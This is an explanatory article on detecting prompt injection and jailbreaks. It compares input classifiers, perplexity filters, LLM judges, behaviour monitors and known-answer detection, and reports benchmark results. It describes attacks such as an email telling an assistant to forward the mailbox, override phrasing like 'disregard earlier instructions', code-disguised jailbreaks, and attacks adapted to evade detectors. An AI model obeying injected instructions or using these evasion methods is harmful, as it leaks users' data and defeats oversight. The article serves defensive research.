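# Detecting manipulated language models: classifying inputs versus monitoring behaviour

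## How a model is manipulated, and the two things a detector can look for

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers turn the model into an assistant largely by telling it in ordinary language what its job is and what it must not do. As it works, the assistant also reads other text, such as web pages, documents and emails. Strangers wrote much of this text, and it can contain instructions too. If the model follows those instead of the instructions from its developer and user, a stranger has redirected the assistant without breaking into the software.

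Defenders look for this kind of manipulation in the text a model reads and in how the model responds to it. An input classifier labels the text malicious or harmless. A behaviour monitor judges the model's answers, proposed actions or internal computation after it has read the text. Both can be right even when they disagree about the same email, because the email may contain an attack that fails to manipulate the model.

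### One stream of text

Most software can keep commands apart from data. In a parameterised query, for example, a programmer writes the database command first and leaves gaps for the data. The database engine never runs what fills the gaps as a command, even if someone types one in. Language models have no such separation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that a model only predicts the next token and makes no distinction between data and instructions. In the article's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV ordering the model to approve it. The model may well comply, because the recruiter's instruction and the CV reach it as one prompt. David C thinks it quite possible that this will never be fixed as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL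 injection, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that someone without its privileges can manipulate into using them.

A language model has only one channel for both commands and data, as the telephone network once did. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that a person could give the telephone switch commands by whistling the right tones, because the network carried its control signals on the same channel as callers' voices. In the 1980s, a new standard, Signaling System 7, fixed this by moving the commands to a channel that callers could not reach.

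Developers use special markers, called role tags, to show the model where their text ends and the user's message or a web page begins. Model companies train their models to give each role its proper weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models use these tags to identify roles. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five different role tags and trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations) to tell which tag surrounded a passage. Because the wording was the same, the probe could learn only the trace that each tag leaves. They then ran the probe on a conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, it rated the passages of the model's own reasoning as 85% likely to be reasoning. The rating was 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user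 tags.

The model's internal representation of who is speaking seems to depend far more on a passage's style than on its label, and an attacker controls the style. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe found the least confusion about roles to 70% where it found the most. That is a correlation, but Ye and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to showing cause. They reworded one kind of attack text to keep its argument but remove its borrowed style, and its success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

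### Agents, injections and jailbreaks

A chatbot manipulated by such text produces a bad answer. An agent, which is a model that can act through other programs called tools, may do something worse. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave, describes how a tool call works (OpenAI, 2025). A message from OpenAI or the developer lists the available tools. The model generates a message addressed to one of them, the application runs the tool and appends the result to the conversation, and the model runs again on the longer conversation. This repeats until the model generates a message that ends its turn.

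An email assistant might have two tools, one that fetches mail and one that sends it. If the user asks it to summarise today's emails and list the deadlines, the intended task is that request plus any legitimate rules the developer has set. The model calls the fetching tool, and the application adds the day's emails to the conversation. Text from everyone who emailed the user today is now in the same sequence as the user's request, and the model's next output could be a summary or a call to the sending tool. The emails are untrusted content, meaning text whose author has no authority over the model.

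*Prompt injection* means placing instructions in a model's input to make it do something other than its intended task. The injection is direct if the user places the instructions and indirect if they arrive in outside content, a distinction that *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also draws. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect kind. It showed that an attacker could affect other people's assistants remotely by planting instructions where an application was likely to retrieve them. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing chatbot and other systems, and identified personal assistants that read email, have access to private data and can send messages as likely targets.

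A *jailbreak* is a user's attempt to make a model break the rules its developer set. Willison (2024), who coined "prompt injection" by analogy with the database attack SQL injection, complains that people keep using the term to mean jailbreaking. Under his definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an injection requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text into one prompt, while a jailbreak targets the safety filters built into the model. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses a narrower definition that counts only instructions from a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which excludes direct injection by the user. Under the wider definition, the two categories overlap. For example, a customer who types a command at a car dealer's sales bot to get a car for a dollar is both injecting an instruction and breaking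 the developer's rules. For detection, it helps to know who the attacker is, because that determines whose instructions the model should still follow.

### Whose instructions count

Model companies publish an order of authority for the instructions a model receives. In the Model Spec, OpenAI puts root rules at the top, which nobody can override in a conversation. System-level instructions, which only OpenAI can supply, come next, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and default guidelines that context can override without an explicit instruction. Tool outputs and quoted text come last and have no authority of their own. A model should treat any instructions in them as information unless somebody higher up has given them authority, as a user does by asking an assistant to follow the steps in a manual.

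Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) has a similar ranking for Claude models: Anthropic, then "operators" (the businesses that build products on the model), then users. Anthropic says this order is not strict, since users have some entitlements that no operator can remove. The document also covers almost exactly the case of the email assistant. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should take their presence into account when deciding what to do for the user.

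Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, put the ordering into a formula. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that role i would accept, starting from the most trusted role. Then, for each role in turn,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains anything, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it is empty.

In words, an instruction from a less trusted role counts only where the model can satisfy it without violating a more trusted one. This rule works well when instructions conflict, but less well for the email assistant. Suppose one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the mailbox to an outside address. The assistant could both summarise the day's mail and forward the mailbox, so the intersection is not empty, and the formula taken literally allows the email's instruction. Ruling it out requires either a developer's instruction to take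 no action the user did not request, or the Model Spec's default that tool outputs carry no authority. Many real injections likewise contradict nothing the user said but request something extra that the user never wanted.

The order of authority is also a training goal that models do not always meet. Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained a version of GPT-5-Mini on thousands of simple conflicts between roles, while a second model invented attacks as training went on. The share of cases in which the trained model kept to the more trusted instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks as they went. These gains are large, but the adaptive attacks still succeeded in more than one case in ten, which leaves attacks for a detector to catch. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company's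 production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so a detector cannot judge the model's behaviour by whether it does what the user asks. The model should keep following the developer's instructions and, above those, the rules of the company that trained it. It should still respect the user's other wishes where they fit within the developer's rules. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor whose developer has told it to help without giving away answers. When a student asks for just the answer, the tutor should start factoring the equation and leave the next step to the student. A monitor that compared the tutor's response only with the student's request would miss a successful jailbreak, because the tutor would have done what the student asked.

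### Four inboxes

In the earlier email assistant example, the user is honest and the manipulation comes from outside. The table shows four versions of the same morning and what two hypothetical, error-free detectors would flag in each. The classifier flags any input that contains an injected instruction, while the monitor flags any response or action that departs from the intended task.

| Case | Today's emails | What the assistant does | Ideal input classifier | Ideal behaviour monitor |
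|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary messages | Summarises them and lists the deadlines | No flag | No flag |
| B | One contains an instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger | Ignores the instruction; summarises and lists as asked | Flag | No flag |
| C | The same as in B | Forwards the mailbox | Flag | Flag |
| D | One gives a false deadline and contains no instruction | Repeats the false deadline in its list | No flag | No flag |

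B and C differ only in what the assistant did. Both involve *injection presence*, meaning that the input contains an injected instruction, whether or not the model follows it. Only C is a *compromise*, in which the model's response or action materially follows the attacker's wishes. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, also separate the two, calling them "distinct events". They do not count a response that quotes, translates, warns about or refuses the injected instruction as a success for the attacker. So if the assistant in case B adds a line to its summary saying that one message asks for the whole mailbox, that is still case B, and rather a good outcome.

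A defender could reasonably want to know about either event. In case B, the defender learns that somebody is sending attacks to this address, perhaps to a thousand others as well, and that the next attempt may be better worded. David C makes a related point about logging, that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so failed attempts can reveal it early. A classifier can also flag an attack before the model has read anything. But the user in case B lost nothing, and a defender who blocks the whole request because the classifier flagged it takes away a summary that would have been fine. If the defender knows whether the model was compromised, they can tell whether there is any damage to stop or repair. In case C, the assistant might well deliver a correct summary while also forwarding the mailbox, and the user would then notice nothing wrong unless a monitor checked actions as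 well as answers.

Case D escapes both detectors. There is no instruction to find, and the assistant did what the user asked with the material it had. If the sender planted the wrong date on purpose, the assistant has in a sense served the sender's wishes, and one could fairly call that a compromise. But a monitor that checks behaviour against the intended task cannot detect it, because that would require knowing the real deadline.

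The monitor's verdicts also depend on how clear the task is. Forwarding a mailbox is plainly not part of summarising it. If the user had told the assistant to review the emails and take whatever action was needed, C would be much harder to distinguish from legitimate work. OpenAI advises users against such broad requests because they make it easier for hidden instructions to mislead the model.

### Counting hits and misses

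Detectors make mistakes, and researchers use a few measures to report them. For example, a test of the email assistant might use 100 inboxes that contain an injected instruction and 1,000 clean ones.

- If a detector flags 90 of the 100, its detection rate is 90%.
- The 10 it misses give it a false negative rate of 10%.
- If it also flags 20 of the 1,000 clean inboxes, its false positive rate is 2%.
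- If the assistant forwards the mailbox in 25 of the 100, the attack success rate is 25%, which is a fact about the assistant and the attacks and not about the detector.

Many detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also disturbs more innocent users. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Suppose two injected inboxes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The injected inbox scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring would average 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still be unusable if the few harmless cases that score very high are enough to swamp the operator with alarms.

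All of these numbers except the attack success rate depend on what the tester counts as an attack. Across the 1,100 inboxes, the ideal classifier flags all 100 that contain injections, and the ideal monitor flags the 25 where the assistant obeyed. If the tester counts injections, the monitor has a detection rate of 25%. If the tester counts compromises, the classifier raises 75 false alarms among 1,075 harmless cases, a false positive rate of 7%. Neither detector has made a mistake, so a table that ranked them on one of these counts would mostly reflect the tester's choice.

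The gap between the counts is also wide in real data. Gupta and Tembey ran 2,000 injection attacks against each of two open-weight models (models whose internals anyone can download and inspect). Every response was judged twice automatically, then reviewed further if the judgments disagreed or were unclear. The attacks succeeded 800 times (40%) on the first model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, and 569 times (28%) on the second, Google's Gemma. The researchers had replaced some failed attacks with strengthened ones that worked, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. Even with these replacements, most of the injections were of type B. Gupta and Tembey therefore calculate AUROC twice for every detector, once for the attacks that succeeded and once for those that failed, against the same 1,000 harmless inputs.

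## The case for classifying inputs, and how it is done

An input classifier reads the day's emails before the assistant does, so a defender who holds back the injected email in cases B and C doesn't need to know whether the assistant would have obeyed it. This is the main argument for classifying inputs, and most of the others come from how little a classifier depends on the model it protects.

### A gate in front of the model

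*PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of seven detectors, describes the usual arrangement, in which a detector sits in front of the model, blocks the inputs it labels malicious and forwards the rest. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, call this "plug-and-play" because a developer can put the same detector in front of any existing model without retraining it. Training the model itself to resist attacks can make it less capable. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, left that kind of defence out of their tests because the retrained models did badly at ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel agents, even when nobody was attacking them.

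Classifiers can also be small and fast. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) timed their classifier, now better known as PIGuard, at about 15 milliseconds per input. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, took 7.9 seconds for the same task. At those speeds, checking fifty documents one after another would take PIGuard under a second and GPT-4o more than six minutes.

When a new style of attack appears, a defender can update a detector to look for it without waiting for a new model. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of open-source guardrails that Meta uses in production. Some of them are scanners that any developer can quickly change by writing a search pattern or a prompt.

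A classifier also leaves a record of failed attempts like the one in case B. Meta's documentation for its PromptGuard 2 classifier, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, recommends the tool for finding bad actors and patterns of misuse as well as for blocking attacks.

These advantages matter only if the classifier can tell attacks from ordinary text. Methods differ mainly in what they treat as a sign of an attack.

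### Pattern lists and perplexity filters

The simplest detector is a list of patterns. Each is usually a regular expression, a search formula that can match many variations on a phrase such as "disregard earlier instructions". *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) uses 26 such detectors as the baseline for judging newer methods, and *PIDS-Bench* treats a rule-based detector as a lower bound. A list takes very little computation to run, and an operator can look up which pattern caused an alarm. But it matches wording, so an attacker can evade it by choosing other words. Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, a post about its own product, makes the same criticism of keyword blocklists and adds that they ignore a word's context.

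Pattern lists also miss attacks that contain no recognisable phrases. In 2023, researchers built software that searches for a string of tokens which, when added to a harmful request, makes a model comply. The strings are often nonsensical, and *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of such attacks, notes that ordinary keyword filters have difficulty with them. Gibberish has a different weakness, which is that a language model predicts it very badly. Perplexity measures how badly. For a text of n tokens,

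log PPL = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If it gave every token 1 in 5,000, the perplexity is 5,000.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two versions of a filter based on this. The first flags a prompt if its overall perplexity exceeds a threshold, which they set at the highest value in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The second applies the same kind of test to each ten-token window. Windows are useful because a short string barely changes the average of a long text. For example, 400 tokens of prose with a perplexity of 20, followed by 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 5,000, have an overall perplexity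 of only about 26. A ten-token window inside the gibberish would still have a perplexity of 5,000.

Across five models, the whole-text filter missed at most 1% of the machine-made attacks and the windowed filter missed none. Jain and colleagues then assumed an attacker who knew about the filter and had the software search for strings that were both fluent and effective. At the strongest fluency setting that still left a working attack, almost all the strings passed the whole-text filter but only 20% passed the windowed one, and the attack worked about as well as making the request without the string. Shortening the string to ten tokens helped the attacker somewhat, and 32% passed the windowed filter. False alarms were a bigger problem, because the filters flagged 6% and 9% of ordinary users' normal instructions on average. The researchers conclude that a perplexity filter is better used to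 select prompts for further checks than to reject them.

Perplexity suits this one family of attacks, and attackers have others. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined 21 texts before and after a newer automated attack called BEAST. The attack raised the highest perplexity in only two of them, and harmless texts varied so much that no single threshold would have worked. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes several automated attacks that Google's testers used on an undefended Gemini 2.0. One appends random tokens, which a perplexity filter has some chance of catching. Others use feedback from failed attempts to refine the injection, and one of these succeeded close to 100% of the time in nearly all settings. An injection written by a language model or a person is likely to be as fluent as any other email, and the instruction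 in case B is an ordinary English sentence.

### One email through a fine-tuned classifier

To catch fluent attacks, developers train a classifier on examples. They usually start with a small pretrained language model, often Microsoft's DeBERTa, and train it further on texts labelled malicious or benign until it gives each new text a useful score between 0 and 1. PromptGuard 2 is one such classifier, with versions of 86 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

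Suppose the email in case B includes a long newsletter and runs to 1,200 tokens. PromptGuard 2 can take only 512 tokens at a time, so the software splits the email into three segments and scores them in parallel, as Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* advises. In Meta's example, a greeting scores 0.001 and an explicit order to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000. The three segments of this email might score 0.01, 0.96 and 0.02. The software compares the highest score with a threshold, commonly 0.5, and the email fails the check. If the software had averaged the scores instead, the two harmless segments would have pulled the result down to 0.33 and the email would have passed.

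Splitting the text can cut an injected sentence in two, which is a reason to let the windows overlap. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors as their documentation specifies, and only one used overlapping windows. Most of the others, including PIGuard, cut off the text at their limit, so they never score an instruction further down. Keeping the highest score also raises the false alarm rate. If each window of harmless text had a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, independently of the others, a document of 20 windows would have an 18% chance. An operator therefore needs to choose the threshold using whole documents of realistic length.

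Once the email has failed, the operator has to do something with it:

- **Block it.** The software drops the email, or stops the task and asks a person. A false alarm can then cost the user the whole task, which is how Liu counts it.
- **Remove the injection.** The assistant gets the rest of the email and can still summarise it. But a classifier that scores windows only narrows the problem down to 512 tokens, and deleting all of them would take out a page of legitimate text.
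- **Warn.** The email goes through with a notice to the user, or goes to a slower and more careful check. This wastes the least when the classifier is wrong, but protects the least if the user clicks past the notice.

### What the training examples call malicious

A classifier of this kind learns what counts as malicious only from its labels, and developers label differently. Meta counts a text as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. The first PromptGuard had a separate label for text that might make a model follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it because the category was too broad to be useful. Under the narrower definition, the email in case B may not count as malicious if it contains a polite request for the mailbox and doesn't mention the assistant's other instructions.

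By contrast, Jacob and colleagues' PromptShield detector looks for injections into the data that an application processes. They treat a message typed straight into a chatbot as benign, because it has no application to hijack and users are unlikely to attack themselves. If a user types a jailbreak that orders the chatbot to ignore its rules, then by their own labels PromptGuard 2 should flag it and PromptShield should let it through.

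The mix of training examples matters as much as the definition. For PIGuard, Li and Liu gathered 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, mostly from 20 public datasets. The public data contained few injections in formats such as CSV files, so they had a language model write more, covering 17 formats in all. After a first round of training, they fed the classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged suggested a learned bias. They then generated 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens, added them to the training data and trained again from scratch. This was meant to reduce the classifier's reliance on trigger words, which causes many false alarms. The finished classifier correctly labelled 77% of attacks and 86% of ordinary harmless inputs.

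Such training may not carry over to new material. Liu set every detector's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate and measured how many injections each one caught. PIGuard caught 95% on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code with planted instructions, but only 2% on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, though none of the attacks used in the test. It also included, as short prompts, 53 of the 62 attacks from a third collection, InjecAgent. When Liu planted all 62 in product names returned by a simulated shop's database, PIGuard caught 52% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 56% of those containing the other nine.

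Training on an attack's wording apparently did not help a detector once the attack's surroundings had changed. The Horizon-Labs detector, whose public training sources contained none of these attacks, caught 82% of them on AgentDojo and all of them in the shop database. It had trained on instructions planted in documents and tool outputs, the kind of input an agent's detector has to screen.

Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) gives a starker example of how training data can affect a classifier. It compares two released classifiers built from the same DeBERTa model. ProtectAI's flagged 4% of harmless texts but caught only 8% of indirect injections. Deepset's caught nearly every attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless texts.

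### PromptShield and the cost of a false alarm

Jacob and colleagues designed PromptShield for a setting where almost all traffic is harmless. They collected ordinary chat messages and application requests, then planted injections in some of the application requests using four standard templates. These add a new task plainly, tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions, pretend that the original task is already finished, or combine these methods. They also added attacks that people had written for a public hacking competition. The training and test data came from different datasets and used different linking phrases in the attacks, so that a detector couldn't do well by memorising either. The main version is a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as PromptGuard 2. They trained it on 20,000 examples, split evenly between attacks and harmless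 texts.

The table shows PromptShield's detection rate at four thresholds. The last three columns apply those rates to a hypothetical service that handles a million inputs a day, of which one in a thousand contains an injection.

| False positive rate | PromptShield's detection rate | Injections caught, of 1,000 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 948 | 9,990 | 9% |
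| 0.5% | 87.8% | 878 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 653 | 999 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 475 | 500 | 49% |

On this service, a 1% false positive rate would mean more than ten false alarms for every real one. Accuracy, the share of all inputs labelled correctly, hides this problem. PromptShield at the 1% setting would label about 99.0% of inputs correctly, but a useless detector that never raised an alarm would label about 99.9% correctly.

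A high AUROC can hide the same problem. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) treats ranking attacks above harmless texts separately from deciding whether to allow or block a text under a limit on false positives. Among PromptShield's smaller versions, for example, one built on DeBERTa had an AUROC of 0.976 and caught 43% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Another, built on a Google model of similar size, had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.971 but caught 71% at the same rate.

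The older detectors did much worse on this test. At a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught 20% of attacks and the first PromptGuard caught 13%, although Meta had reported 71% for PromptGuard on its own data. PromptShield did better partly because it is larger, and its training data was built to the same plan as the test data, though not from the same sources. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that they should not have used the test data to choose the thresholds, since an operator has to choose them in advance.

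The researchers found that training the detector on chat messages greatly reduced false alarms on chat but, at the strictest threshold, lowered the detection rate on application data from 71% to 54%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on who runs the detector. A model company that screens all its traffic has to handle chat messages, while a developer may need to screen only one application.

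Meta designed PromptGuard 2 to catch more attacks at low false positive rates with a small model. Meta reports that, at a 1% false positive rate, the 86-million-parameter version catches 97.5% of attacks and the 22-million-parameter version 88.7%, compared with 21.2% for the first PromptGuard. AUROC rose only from 0.987 for the old model to 0.998 for the larger new one. Meta attributes the improvement to an added training penalty for overconfident predictions on harmless examples, which leaves the highest scores for texts that resemble known attacks.

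These figures come from a private English-language test of direct jailbreaks. For instructions hidden in outside content, Liu found that the larger version caught 69% on AgentDojo, 58% in the shop database and 10% on BIPIA, again at a 1% false positive rate. That pattern fits Meta's definition, because AgentDojo's attacks openly address the model and tell it to change what it is doing, while most of BIPIA's are much less direct.

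### Asking a general model

A general model can also classify text without special training. In PromptArmor, Shi and colleagues ask an off-the-shelf model whether a piece of data contains an injection and, if so, to copy out the injected passage. Models often change spacing or punctuation when they copy, so the software searches the original for the same words in the same order, allowing other characters between them. It deletes the match and passes the rest to the agent. In case B, the assistant would get the email without the line about forwarding the mailbox and could still summarise it.

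On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, PromptArmor flagged 0.56% of clean tool outputs and missed 0.13% of contaminated ones. At least one of four standard attacks worked in 55% of the scenarios without a defence, and in none with PromptArmor. Under attack, the agent completed 72% of its users' tasks with PromptArmor and 64% without it. The undefended agent also ran on GPT-4.1, so the same model that often followed injected instructions could nearly always identify them when asked. This is perhaps the best argument for judging the text separately, because it suggests that recognising an injection can be much easier than resisting one.

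The result depends heavily on the judge. GPT-3.5, a much older model, missed 60% of injections when Shi and colleagues gave it the same prompt, because it couldn't interpret the term "prompt injection". Adding a definition cut the misses to 16% but raised the false positive rate from almost zero to 11%. The smallest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models flagged 63% of clean inputs. When it reasoned before answering, it missed 76% of attacks. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model came close to GPT-4.1. In Liu's tests, two judges with 7 and 8 billion parameters caught between 54% and 78% of the injections in agents' tool outputs at a 1% false positive rate.

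The wording of the judge's prompt also affects the results. Fomin tried four prompts with a Llama model as the judge, and the detection rate for indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%, while the false positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. The prompt defines what counts as an attack, as labels do for a trained classifier. Liu asked the judge whether the text was an attempt to get the assistant to do something the user hadn't requested. On BIPIA, the Qwen judge caught most of the attacks planted in code but only 1% of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu did not vary the prompt, so it is unclear how much its wording contributed to the missed attacks.

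Shi and colleagues also let an automated attacker evolve new attack templates against an agent guarded by PromptArmor. The best templates succeeded 0.3% of the time against the guarded agent. Against an undefended agent they succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 70% for templates evolved without the guard. As with the perplexity filter, adapting to evade the detector seems to have weakened the attack. However, this was only one automated method, and a judge that reads the suspect text is itself a language model that someone could try to manipulate.

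### Filters for harmful content

Companies also defend against jailbreaks with a different kind of classifier, which looks for harmful subject matter instead of attempts to take control. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model fine-tuned for this purpose. Cloudflare screens prompts with its third version, which labels each one "safe" or "unsafe" and names a category. Meta distributes Llama Guard and PromptGuard as separate tools, and either can correctly pass an input that the other flags. For example, a content filter is likely to pass a request to forward a mailbox, because the request mentions nothing violent or hateful. A blunt request for help with a violent crime doesn't try to override anything, so an injection detector is likely to miss it. ProtectAI's injection detector caught none of the plainly harmful requests in Fomin's tests.

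A content filter can check the model's answer as well as the prompt. Checking the answer makes it partly a behaviour monitor, but it judges whether the answer is harmful, not whether the model has kept to its task. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested filters on both prompts and answers in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They assembled 417 harmful requests in ten categories, paired each with a harmless request on the same topic, and disguised the harmful ones with published jailbreak methods.

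How often an attack passed the filters depended heavily on how it disguised the request. One method, CodeChameleon, hides the request inside a programming exercise. When it was used against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 5% of the prompts and 24% of the answers, and 76% of the attempts passed both checks. Llama Guard flagged 56% of the prompts and 61% of the answers, and 20% of the attempts passed both. Another method, which adapts its prompts to the model under attack, passed OpenAI's filter 14% of the time and Llama Guard 1% of the time. Many of the attempts that passed did no harm, because the model had refused and the answer contained nothing to flag. Even without a filter, CodeChameleon got a harmful answer only 38% of the time.

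Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every jailbreak method they tried can be detected by at least one filter, and that earlier studies, which left filters out, may have overstated the danger. They also think filters could better balance catching attacks against allowing harmless requests. The first PromptGuard, which they included for comparison, flagged at least 99% of the prompts from each method they ran against Llama 3.1. But in Li and Liu's tests it also flagged 73% of harmless inputs, so some of that success probably comes from flagging most inputs, harmful or not. A defender who ran all the filters and blocked whatever any of them flagged would also get every filter's false alarms.

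## The case for monitoring behaviour, and tests of whether a model still obeys

An attacker can word an instruction to forward a mailbox as an order, a polite request, a note to the IT department or a sentence in Welsh. An input classifier has to recognise all of these, or find something they have in common, whereas a behaviour monitor has to detect that an assistant meant to summarise emails is forwarding the mailbox instead.

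### What an attacker cannot vary

The attacker controls the wording of an attack, but the attack succeeds only if it changes the model's behaviour. The defender also knows what instructions the model had before it read the suspect text. A monitor can therefore look for departures from those instructions without needing a list of past attacks.

Hermes Labs, which makes a tool of this kind, argues in *Read the Behavior, Not the Input* that the best attacks read like ordinary requests, so a classifier trained on old phrasings will miss new ones however much data it gets. This claim is too strong, since the Horizon-Labs classifier did well on attacks that its public training sources didn't contain. But PIGuard's collapse on AgentDojo fits the argument.

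Monitoring behaviour also shows which attacks succeed. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested models on injections in web pages. The models followed the injected instructions in only a minority of 5,200 runs, though some models in several families did so. In some cases a model identified an injection and the injected instruction still took effect, so a defender who knows only that a model recognised an attack cannot conclude that the attack failed.

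However, models also depart from their instructions for reasons other than manipulation. In many of the same runs, the page was too long for the model, which failed before producing anything usable. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor that reads both the context and the response, uses the rule that an invalid answer to the assigned task, or any extra task, indicates an injection. Applied strictly, that rule would classify a model that failed on a long web page as having been attacked. AgentWatcher partly guards against this by also requiring the monitor to copy out the injected text.

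Computer security has an older version of this contrast. A signature-based detector matches activity against known attacks, so somebody must already know about an attack or the flaw behind it. Ko (1995), in *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs*, proposed an alternative for programs that run with special privileges, whose flaws are often subtle and hard to find. The defender specifies what each program should do, based on its function and the system's security policy. A monitor then reads the log of what the program did and reports any violation, whichever flaw made it possible. Ko's prototype detected several known attacks instantly. An input classifier is roughly like the signature matcher, and the intended task is like the specification. But "summarise today's emails" is a much vaguer specification than Ko had, and some agents lack even a fixed plan. *On the Relative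 Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which compares an agent's behaviour with a reference agent's, excludes agents whose model chooses every tool call as it goes, because they have no plan from before they read untrusted text that could serve as a reference.

### Known-answer detection

Checks on an agent's real actions have to work with whatever the user happened to ask for. Known-answer detection avoids the problem by giving a model a different task, one so simple that the defender knows the exact answer in advance. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, credit the idea to a 2022 post by Yohei Nakajima. It works as follows:

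1. The software generates a random key k, such as seven letters.
2. It writes a test instruction, s(k), telling a model to repeat k once and ignore the text that follows.
3. It appends the suspect text x and gives the result to a detection model, g.
4. It searches the model's output for k, and raises an alarm if k is absent.

With ‖ meaning that one text follows another in the same prompt, the rule is

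x is contaminated if k ∉ g(s(k) ‖ x), and clean if k ∈ g(s(k) ‖ x).

In case A of the email example, x is a batch of ordinary messages. The detection model should repeat the key, and the software then passes the emails to the assistant. In case C, one email contains the instruction to forward the mailbox. If the detection model follows that instruction, it might output a line saying that it is forwarding the messages. The key is missing, so the software raises an alarm. Nothing leaves the mailbox, because the detection model has no email tools. It is also very unlikely to produce the right key by accident, because seven capital letters can form about eight billion keys.

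*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a "premortem check". Like an input classifier, the check runs before the assistant reads anything, but it relies on a model's reaction to the text, so nobody has to define malicious text or collect examples of it.

The test usually measures the reaction of a separate model, though, which limits what an alarm can mean. Cases B and C contain exactly the same emails, so the test gives the same result for both and cannot predict whether the assistant would have ignored the instruction. Known-answer detection uses a compromise of one model as evidence of injection presence in another's input.

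Using the same model for both jobs doesn't solve this. Liu and colleagues tried it with two models that others had trained to resist injections, and attacked them with text optimised to pass the test. As detectors, the models missed 99% and 95% of the contaminated texts. Of the texts that got through, 5% and 4% still made the same model carry out the injected task when its real job was to identify hate speech, even though it had resisted the injected instruction during the test. Scores on the real job also fell, from 0.65 to 0.45 for one model and from 0.70 to 0.50 for the other, so even the attacks that failed to impose a new task did some damage.

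### DataSentinel, a detector trained to be easily diverted

Resistance to injection, though useful in an assistant, is a defect in this kind of detector, because a model that ignores injected instructions will keep repeating the key and so miss the injection. Liu and colleagues therefore trained their detection model to be more vulnerable. They framed the training as a game between a defender, who adjusts the detection model, and a simulated attacker, who adjusts the contaminated texts.

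Let ℓ(k, output) be a loss, a number that is small when the model is likely to produce the key. Let x_c stand for contaminated texts and x_t for clean ones. The defender trains g to minimise

−mean ℓ(k, g(s(k) ‖ x_c)) + β · mean ℓ(k, g(s(k) ‖ x_t)).

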